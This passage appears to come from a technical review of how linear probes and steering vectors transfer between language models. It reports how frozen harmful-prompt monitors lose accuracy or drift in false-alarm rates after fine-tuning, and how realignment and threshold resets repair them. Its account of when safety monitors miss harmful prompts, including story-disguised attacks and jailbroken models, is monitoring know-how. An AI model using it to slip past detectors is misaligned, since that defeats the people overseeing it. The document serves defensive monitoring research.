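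Random vectors also produce part of the steering effect for one of Sadeghi and Becker's concepts, "unknown". At the same side effect, a random vector made Llama admit ignorance on 7% more of the questions where it was wrong and unsure. The figures were 9% for Qwen and 1% for Gemma. Qwen's vector achieved 13% in Llama and Llama's own achieved 44%, so Qwen's had 30% of the native effect. Subtracting the random vector's effect from both numbers lowers that share to about 17%, and the same correction lowers the range for all six pairs from 30–79% to roughly 14–71%. The gap between probes and steering vectors for "unknown" is therefore larger than it appears without the correction.

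### Why steering vectors lose more

Differences between the models' upper layers cannot by themselves cause the gap between probe and steering results, even though steering works through those layers and a probe ignores them. Sadeghi and Becker divided the effect of the transferred vector by that of the target's own vector, and both acted through the target's upper layers. If the map were exact on the texts that define the concept, the transferred difference of means would be identical to the target's own, and the ratio would be 1 whatever the upper layers did. The loss therefore has to start with the map, either because the fitting data did not determine it well enough for these texts or because no linear map relates the two models' activations on them.

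The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13–26% on the texts about truthfulness and 23–47% on the reviews. Steering also transferred better for sentiment than for truthfulness in every pair of models, as one would expect if errors in the maps made transfer worse.

The same errors in the map between models can harm a steering vector more than a probe. Moving a probe by ridge regression amounts to fitting its scores directly, but no comparable step fits a steering vector to its counterpart in the target model. Errors along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary also harm steering more than probing.

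Sadeghi and Becker found that, to a first approximation, only the component of a steering vector along the target model's own difference-of-means vector changes the behaviour. A transferred vector that has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's own vector should therefore have about 60% of the effect of the target's own vector at the same length. For truthfulness and sentiment, the cosines were 0.53–0.81 in ten of the twelve cases, similar to the fractions of the effect that the transferred vectors kept.

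The other two cases, sentiment vectors moved into Gemma, don't fit this account. Their cosines with Gemma's own vector were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's difference of means seems to consist mostly of directions unrelated to sentiment, which the transferred vectors left out while keeping the useful part. The angle between a transferred vector and the target's own therefore can't reliably replace a test of the target's behaviour.

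The experiments of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that missing data cause much of the loss, since using prompts similar to the task's but from other datasets raised refusal steering from 54% to 88%. They also cast doubt on the idea that probes generally transfer better. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, the tool for choosing answers recovered only 16% of its gain on ARC, less than the refusal vector did, although the uncertainty was large (−23% to 46%). However, these reading tools are differences of means and were moved by the steering rule, so they are not a fair test of probes moved by the probe rule. Someone could settle the matter by repeating Sadeghi and Becker's comparison with maps fitted on unlabelled texts about each concept, from datasets not used in the test. If the models represent the concepts in linearly related ways, the gap should mostly close.

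A transferred vector may not do what it did in the source model, even if it matches the target's own vector perfectly, because the two models' upper layers can react differently to equivalent vectors. When Chen and colleagues fed mapped activations into another model's remaining layers, the combined model predicted text worse than the weaker of the two models alone in five of six cases, and about equally well in the sixth. Murphy and Brostow steered each language model with its own vector for the same word and compared the side effects across models. The rank correlation was only 0.44–0.45 for J-lens vectors and 0.62–0.68 for vectors made from average activations.

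## Frozen probes after fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune a model to change its output probabilities, so the original and updated models don't meet the theorem's premise of equal outputs. An operator who keeps using an old probe on the updated model is assuming, without support from the theorem, that training changed the activations only slightly or only in ways that don't affect the probe.

Equal outputs would not guarantee that a frozen probe still works. The theorem allows the new representations to be the old ones multiplied by any invertible matrix *M*. The correct probe weights are then M⁻ᵀw, which equal the old weights w only if Mᵀw = w. Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so it tends to keep roughly the same axes, but only experiments can show how closely they match.

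If fine-tuning moves an activation from h1 to h2 = h1 + *u*, the probe's score changes by w·u. Only movement along *w* therefore affects the score, and AUROC falls only if that movement differs enough between texts to reorder them. For example, if two harmful texts score 3 and 2 and two harmless ones score 1 and 0, the AUROC is 1. If only the harmless text at 1 rises, to 2.5, it overtakes one harmful text and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

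### Small fine-tunes and compressed models

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and applied them to up to twelve altered versions of each model. Five of the alterations were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Three of these kept the added weights separate (one set each for general instructions, safety and privacy), three merged the same sets into the model, and one trained a safety set on top of a quantised model, a combination known as QLoRA.

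Duan used four monitors, one each for harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the last one the refusal monitor. Every probe used the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at one of six fixed layers. Duan trained five probes per setting, each on a different subsample. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample is a cell. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

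Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
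| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is very clear in both models. The exact percentages are less certain, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight sets of added weights, four per model. As a check, Duan trained the safety set three times with different random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. The higher figure for QLoRA also needs care because it covers only a safety fine-tune, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training.

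Monitors differed as much as updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

These shares include the quantised models, which had only 16 large drops across all their cells. At least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned privacy cells, or 82%, must therefore have had a large drop.

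Part of the gap between the monitors comes from how the change is measured. If scores follow bell curves, a fall of 0.05 means that the privacy probe, starting from 0.848, has lost 19% of the separation between the classes, while the refusal probe, starting from 0.993, has lost 35%. The privacy monitor therefore reaches a fall of 0.05 after losing less separation. But the median changes correspond to losses of roughly 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal, so the privacy monitor still degrades more by this measure. Duan suggests that personal data may occupy directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning displaces more easily, and notes that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles such data. However, the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable under safety fine-tuning, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily break its monitor.

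Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much performance a frozen probe will lose, using facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the type of update and the geometry of the old probe. Its ranking of the losses correlated with the actual ranking at 0.67–0.72 on held-out updates, monitors and models, compared with 0.58–0.64 for the best lookup tables of past averages. The advantage was smallest, at 0.03, on held-out models, the case an operator with a new model would face.

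### Repairing a stale probe

Fine-tuning can break a probe by erasing or moving the information it used. Duan tested which had happened by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly survived.

Realigning the activations can therefore be a useful alternative to labelling new data. The operator uses unlabelled prompts to fit the probe rule's reverse map *N*, from the updated model's activations to the old model's, and then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This map should be easier to estimate than one between unrelated models if it is close to the identity. Before discarding the old model, the operator has to save its activations on those prompts, or just the old probe's scores if using a ridge map.

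In a smaller grid of 216 cells, Duan compared realignment with more demanding repairs, up to retraining with labels. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.98 to 0.80 would pass at 0.81.

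The AUROCs are more convincing. The privacy probes had lost 0.13–0.15, and the best label-free maps brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. The harmfulness probes recovered to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse than applying no map, so the recovery depends on correctly matched activations.

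*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that an affine map fitted on unlabelled pairs restored it in all nine cases. A rotation corrected only about half of the drift. Full recovery required a map that also stretched the space, along about 16 to 64 directions. Under another training objective, which pulled activations towards their own reconstructions from text, newly trained probes lost accuracy too, because the training had erased information that no realignment can restore.

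Realignment may not always work as well as it did for Duan. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe an anonymous conference submission, *Fighting the Drift*, that tracked frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. By their account, label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a retrained one, but its performance sometimes levelled off below the retrained probe's and was sometimes worse than the frozen probe's.

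### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos studied much heavier training and found much smaller losses. He trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples produced with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

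The probes had to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos always tested them on a type of prompt absent from the training data, together with its contrasting type, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising how one type looks. He also measured how far the safety direction (the difference between the average unsafe and average safe activations) had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
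|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results are considerably uncertain because they rest on only 450 prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is greater. The results therefore don't rule out what Duan would call a large drop for that model, but the agreement across families makes such a drop unlikely as a general pattern.

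An old probe can also keep its AUROC and still do worse than a new one. In all eight cases, the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successor than in its base model, and the old probes scored 0.006–0.033 below probes trained on the successors. Similarly, Wu and Wei found that probes for true statements in OLMo-3 made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of labels tested.

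### What a rotation should cost

A probe keeps most of its class separation after a rotation of 35° if the two classes form round clouds of equal spread. Suppose the centres of the clouds are d′ standard deviations apart, and the line between them has turned by an angle θ away from the probe's direction. A round cloud has the same spread in every direction, so the centres are d′ cos θ standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is about 82% at 35°.

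For θ = 30°, this share is 0.87. The AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the successor's own probe has an AUROC of 0.93, its d′ is 2.09. The old probe's d′ is then 1.81 and its AUROC is 0.90, about three points lower.

Based on the measured angles, the old probes should keep 0.82–0.86 of the separation in the distilled models, but they kept 0.88–0.98. This can happen when the activations within each class are spread more widely in some directions than in others. Suppose the probe is (1, 0) and the difference between the class averages changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.58), a rotation of 30°. The difference along the old probe is still 1. If the spread within each class is the same along both coordinates, a new probe could use the second coordinate to gain 15% in separation, so the old one would keep 87% of what is available. If the spread is three times as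 large along the second coordinate, the new probe gains only about 2%, and the old one keeps 98%.

Tsatsos rightly treats the excess over cos θ as exploratory. The comparison has only four data points (p = 0.035), and in the chat models the difference was positive for two families and negative for the other two.

Directions unrelated to safety also rotated by comparable amounts under distillation. Tsatsos tested 38 such control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The measured angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, a few coordinates with huge values dominate, and the cosine for one family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out.

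Shire and Kim measured how activations moved in LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. The average activation on harmless prompts moved almost perpendicular to the probe, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.06. But for the two safety fine-tunes, the cosine was three to five times that of a typical random direction, so training on safety data moved these activations along the probe more than chance would.

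### How much of the signal is in the words

A probe could also survive an update because it relies on simple features of the prompt. Tsatsos compared his probes with a classifier that uses only short character sequences from it. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and the base probes beat it by 0.15–0.20. On OR-Bench its AUROC was 0.640, and the probes' margin was 0.03 for Llama and 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. The probes also flagged more of the harmless but alarming prompts after distillation, 38–68% compared with 29–42% on the base models, even though their AUROC stayed stable.

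So the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Any model that still understands English probably has to represent that appearance, whatever else its training changes. A probe for something subtler, such as whether the model itself is lying, might not work as well after fine-tuning.

### Released updates and stages of post-training

Other work on released models mostly agrees with Tsatsos about rankings. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes for harmful prompts on 16 public updates, including updates from base to chat models and from one version to the next. At the layer they had selected beforehand, no AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria. The probes' thresholds were far less stable than their AUROCs.

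Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous submissions from October 2026. *The Base Case* trained probes on several checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and tested each probe on the other checkpoints and on fine-tunes of the final model. It found that the probes' rankings held but their scores shifted relative to a fixed threshold. According to its subtitle, probes trained on the base model withstand later training best. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* studied probes that predict the errors of vision-language models and found that post-training mostly shifts all the scores together.

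Most of the change seems to happen early in post-training. *Fighting the Drift* found that most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes was already present after the supervised stage, when a base model learns from example answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect whether an OLMo model recognises a test. Probe directions from the supervised and later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 with the base model's direction at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. On these figures, a probe trained after the supervised stage should transfer best to the later stages, which seems to conflict with the conclusion of *The Base Case*. Both could still be right, because rotation also predicted transfer poorly in Tsatsos's experiments.

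Not every probe trained on a base model transfers to the fine-tuned model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked base models for numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the activations on a neutral sentence about the occupation. When applied to the chat versions of two Gemma models and Yi-6B, the probes often predicted the answers that the chat models gave once jailbroken. The probes did much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases probes trained on the chat model also did badly. The probes were scored by correlation, which, like AUROC, stays the same if all the predictions shift by the same amount.

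Shire and Kim cite a less favourable result by Das and Fioretto, whose privacy probes lost accuracy at most layers when moved from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so a shift in the probes' scores could explain that loss even if the ranking of examples stayed the same.

### Why Duan and Tsatsos disagree

The studies differ in too many ways at once to isolate a cause.

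| Study | Probe trained on | Updates | Layers | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | chat models | LoRA fine-tunes | six fixed layers | median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | chat models | LoRA and QLoRA, 256 or 512 examples of refusals | the same six, averaged | −0.048 to −0.098 |
| Tsatsos | base models | distillation, instruction tuning | selected on the base model | −0.011 to +0.027 |
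| Shire and Kim | base and chat models | public releases | selected on the old model | at most 0.006 either way |

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because distillation on 800,000 samples is a far larger intervention than a small LoRA fine-tune. Short fine-tunes may even be more disruptive than long ones. In Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, activations on harmless prompts moved about twice as far after 25 training steps as after 400. But the same runs lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference.

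The dataset might also explain the difference in stability. Duan's most stable monitor used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and his least stable one detected personal data, which Tsatsos did not test. However, Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes lost 5–10 points after refusal fine-tuning, so XSTest alone does not make a probe stable. Tsatsos's testing on unseen types of prompt might matter more. If a probe relies on fragile details of particular prompt types, those details don't raise its score on unseen types even before the update, so the score has less room to fall.

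Layer choice probably contributes. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at layers other than the selected one. Duan's figures pool layers that might not be chosen for a deployed probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes lost at most 1.2 points when they combined all six layers but 6.5–13 points with a single layer, so the benefit seems to come from combining layers rather than from the anchors.

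Regularisation could matter too. A weakly penalised probe can put large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, so small shifts along those directions would change its scores. When Shire and Kim weakened the penalty, the worst loss over all layers grew from 0.106 to 0.157. Tsatsos used the same weaker setting and still found little loss, so regularisation is at most part of the explanation.

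The remaining possible explanation is token position. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, and fine-tuning on answers may change the activation there more than elsewhere. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, which probably reflects the content of the prompt more and the coming answer less. In Duan's own check on 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 and probes on prompts lost 0.030, which fits this explanation. One of Shire and Kim's checks fits it too. When they switched to the last position of the chat format, the AUROC change for OLMo-2 from the base model to supervised fine-tuning reached −0.048, although the switch also changed the layer and the penalty. Running Tsatsos's probes on Duan's fine-tuned models, and changing one of these choices at a time, would show which matters.

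## Alarm thresholds after a model changes

AUROC does not depend on a detector's threshold, so a frozen probe can rank prompts as well after a model update as before and still raise far too many or far too few alarms.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution, and the scores of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows how the same threshold performs when every score rises by half a standard deviation, and when every score shrinks to 84% of its value.

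| Change to all scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| plus 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| times 0.84 | 0.3% | 59% | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same because neither change alters the order of the scores. Fine-tuning can cause a shift like the one in the second row, and a regression map can cause shrinkage like that in the third. If a map from the new activations to the old ones explains 70% of the variance in the old scores, the predicted scores have 70% of that variance, so their standard deviation is √0.7, or about 0.84, times the original.

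A given shift multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target rate is lower. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies it by 2.5 if the target is 5%, by 3.4 if it is 1%, and by 4.8 if it is 0.1%. Services with heavy traffic are the most affected because they need low targets.

### Frozen thresholds on public updates

Shire and Kim also measured how much false-positive rates changed in their 16 public updates, where AUROC moved by at most 0.0058. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using activations averaged over each prompt's tokens. They set the threshold so that 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it on the old model, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. Because only a few prompts determine a 1% threshold, they averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

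The first phase covered seven updates, six of them from a base model to its chat version. Two were also tested on a second dataset, which made nine test cells. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The second phase covered nine updates, nearly all between chat models, with one cell each. The rate at least doubled in two of these cells and fell by more than half in one. The table shows seven of the 18 cells.

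| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
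| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate rose most after Mistral's base-to-chat update, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor in the table is higher than the ratio of these averages because it averages the ratios from the individual splits.) With a million harmless prompts a day, the detector would raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. False alarms were more common on safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, where the share flagged at a middle layer rose from 5% to 48%.

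In all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the detector also caught more harmful prompts, as one would expect if all scores had shifted upwards. The update of Mistral's chat model from v0.1 to v0.2 is more dangerous, because the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 74% to 37%. False alarms also fell, which an operator could even mistake for an improvement. Mistral's two updates changed AUROC by similar small amounts, so AUROC does not show which way a detector has failed.

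The two phases don't show that updates between chat models are safer. Shire and Kim gave the models plain text in the first phase and mostly used each model's chat format in the second, so the format could explain the difference. They also repeated the second phase with activations from the last position of the chat format, and the false-positive rate fell by more than half in three of the nine cells and doubled in none. That check also reselected the layer and the penalty, but it suggests that last-token detectors may be more likely to miss harm after an update.

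What the model learns during an update also affects how well the alarm threshold works. In LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, 25 steps on ordinary instructions brought the false-positive rate at the worst layer to 1.6 times its target, while 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, brought it to 21 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm.

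A looser target reduces the relative change but does not remove the problem. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help much. The rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells with the neural network and in eight with the linear probe.

### Predicting the new false-positive rate

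The changes in the false-positive rate mostly follow from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these were μ0 and σ0 before the update and are μ1 and σ1 after it, the two-moment model of Shire and Kim replaces each old score by

μ1 + (old score − μ0) · σ1/σ0

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. This keeps the shape of the old distribution and changes only its position and width. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. An old score of 2 becomes 2.8, which exceeds the threshold of 2.33. If the scores are normal, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5.4%.

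Shire and Kim fixed their predictions for the second phase before computing any of its evaluation scores. Their two-moment model, which allows for changes in both mean and spread, matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 46 for a model that allowed only a shift. Most of these rates were easy to match because they had barely changed. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model matched 17 and the shift-only model matched nine. The change in spread is therefore an important part of the drift.

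The two-moment model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates, so it explains a change without forecasting it. For a practical check, Shire and Kim took the mean and standard deviation from stored harmless prompts only, and tested the result on other harmless prompts. The check treats the scores as normal and computes the ratio

P(Z > (t − μ1)/σ1) / P(Z > (t − μ0)/σ0),

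where *Z* is a standard normal variable and *t* is the threshold. It raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above the ratio is about 5.4, so the operator would get a warning. The check needs no labels beyond knowing that the stored prompts are harmless.

The table compares this check with alternatives on 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

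| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Ratio from mean and standard deviation | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting the alarms on the stored prompts works about as well as the formula, at least with 1,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, only about two score above a 1% threshold, so the count is very noisy. The formula uses all 200 scores, and at that size it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any change in the distribution, including changes that have little effect near the threshold, so it gives many needless warnings.

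General measures of similarity between two models' activations are not much help in judging whether an alarm threshold still works. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, a shift and uniform stretching. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the detector's false-positive rate more than tripled. A small change in the activations along the probe's direction is enough to cause this.

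### Why realignment can leave the threshold wrong

Realignment restored the AUROC of Duan's stale probes, but Duan did not report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim measured these rates by fitting ridge and Procrustes maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, then applying the old probe and threshold to the mapped activations. AUROC stayed acceptable by Duan's criteria throughout, although it had been acceptable without any repair. The table counts the cases in which the false-positive rate after mapping still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

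| Set | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Shrinkage could explain the poor results with ridge maps. Moving a probe through a ridge map amounts to predicting its old scores from the new activations. With least squares, each old score is a prediction plus an uncorrelated error, so the variances of the predictions and errors add up to the variance of the old scores. If the errors account for 30% of that variance, the predictions have only 70% of it. The ridge penalty reduces the variance of the predictions further. The threshold stays the same, so fewer harmless prompts reach it.

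Even a good map can shrink the scores too much for a strict threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the target false-positive rate is 1%, a map that explains 90% of the variance gives a rate of 0.7%. At 70% the rate is 0.3%, and at 50% it is 0.05%. The rate stays within a factor of 1.5 of the target only if the map explains at least 88% of the variance in the harmless prompts' scores. Maps between separately trained models often fit much worse than that, so we shouldn't expect a probe's threshold to carry over between them.

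A Procrustes map is a rotation, so it can't reduce the total spread of the activations. But it can change the spread along the probe's direction by rotating a direction with more or less spread towards it. This may be why Procrustes did better than ridge but still missed the target in 13 of 27 cases.

The evidence supports shrinkage only as part of the explanation. Shire and Kim do not report whether the rates with ridge maps were too low, as shrinkage implies, or too high. The two-moment model allows for any change in spread, so it should predict the rates after realignment if narrower scores were the whole problem. With Procrustes maps, it predicted them to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. With ridge maps, it did so in every case for the LoRA fine-tunes, but in only 56% of cases in the first phase and 63% in the second. Ridge maps must therefore also have changed the shape of the score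 distribution, at least near the threshold, possibly because 1,000 prompts are far too few to determine a map between models with thousands of dimensions.

The advantage of Procrustes also depended on the setup. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted the maps on the probe's own training prompts plus 1,000 harmful ones. Across all layers, Procrustes came closer to the target than ridge in only two of seven updates. With a more weakly regularised probe, it came closer in six of seven. Operators should therefore measure a probe's false-positive rate after realigning it, whichever map they use.

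### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest remedy is to keep the old probe and reset its threshold. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scores them with the probe, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to 0.98–1.02 times its target. It also corrects for shrinkage after realignment, because the new threshold is computed from the narrower scores.

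The false-positive rate after a single re-set can differ from those averages by chance. If an operator aims for 1% and has 1,000 stored prompts, only about ten of them determine the new threshold, and the resulting rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The operator will therefore usually get a rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 5,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points.

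The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that the detector will meet. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission that followed probes through post-training, also reset thresholds on harmless prompts, with a target rate of 5%. This restored the rate only when the prompts came from the population originally used to validate the threshold. In the submission, updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

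Thresholds can fail to carry over between datasets even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored harmless prompts. An operator could choose the new threshold so that the detector flags the same share of all traffic as before the update. This works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. If that share grows, harmful prompts account for more of the fixed number of alarms, so the threshold rises and the detector becomes less sensitive. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 12–31% of its target and the detector caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

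Another repair keeps the threshold and updates the averages that the probe subtracts from its inputs. Half of the original training prompts were harmful, so their averages lay between the two classes. Averages from live traffic lie close to the harmless prompts, which makes those prompts look more harmful to the probe. The false alarm rate was 5–24 times the target when the updated averages came from traffic that was 1% harmful, and 1.0–1.7 times the target when they came from the probe's original training prompts.

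### What harmless prompts cannot reveal

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but doesn't show how many harmful prompts the detector misses. In the example with normal scores, suppose an update raises the scores of harmless prompts by 0.5 and leaves those of harmful prompts unchanged. With the new threshold of 2.83, the detector again flags 1% of harmless prompts, but it catches only 57% of harmful ones, down from 75%. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961, which is less than half the drop that Duan counts as large.

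The result was similar after Mistral's base-to-chat update. With the re-set threshold, the detector caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the other first-phase cells, detection stayed close to its earlier level or improved.

Duan's results show a larger loss. For monitors of harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. For monitors of high-stakes situations, the median falls were 0.014 and 12 percentage points. Resetting the threshold could not have recovered the lost detection, because these comparisons hold the false-positive rate at 1%.

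All these checks assume that nobody is tampering with the update. Even then, measuring missed harms requires labelled harmful prompts. With 400 such prompts and a true detection rate of 70%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a fall like the one from 75% to 57% would be easy to detect.

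## What an audit of one model establishes about another

An audit of a model's internals usually includes a tool (such as a probe), a threshold, a test set and the error rates on that set. It may also include a causal claim, such as "this direction makes the model refuse", or a claim of absence, such as "this model has no hidden trigger". Some of these parts transfer to a second model much more easily than others.

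| Part of the audit | Equal outputs on every input | Estimated map between separately trained models | Fine-tuned successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | final-layer tools move exactly; no guarantee for middle layers | a candidate to test | a candidate to test, often without a map |
| Threshold | carries over with a moved final-layer probe | set it again | set it again |
| Test set | texts and labels carry over | texts carry over; labels of the model's own behaviour do not | texts carry over; labels of the model's own behaviour do not |
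| Error rates | carry over for a moved final-layer probe | measure again | measure again |
| Causal claim | carries over for final-layer directions, not for named neurons or attention heads | repeat the intervention | repeat the intervention |
| Claim of absence | carries over for behaviour and for linear patterns in the final layer | does not carry over | does not carry over |

The column for equal outputs also assumes equal widths and the diversity condition.

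Even test sets can be hard to reuse, because some labels depend on the model under audit. For one of their attack sets, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini disguise attack requests as stories, and an automatic grader verified that the model's responses were harmful.

An audit also needs to measure several error rates. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42% of those disguised as stories. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. There is no reason to expect that changing the model would alter all four rates by the same factor.

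### Where the exact guarantee is least needed

Auditors would probably gain little from studying one model's internals and applying the findings to every model with the same outputs, even though the identifiability theorem seems to allow it, for the reasons given below.

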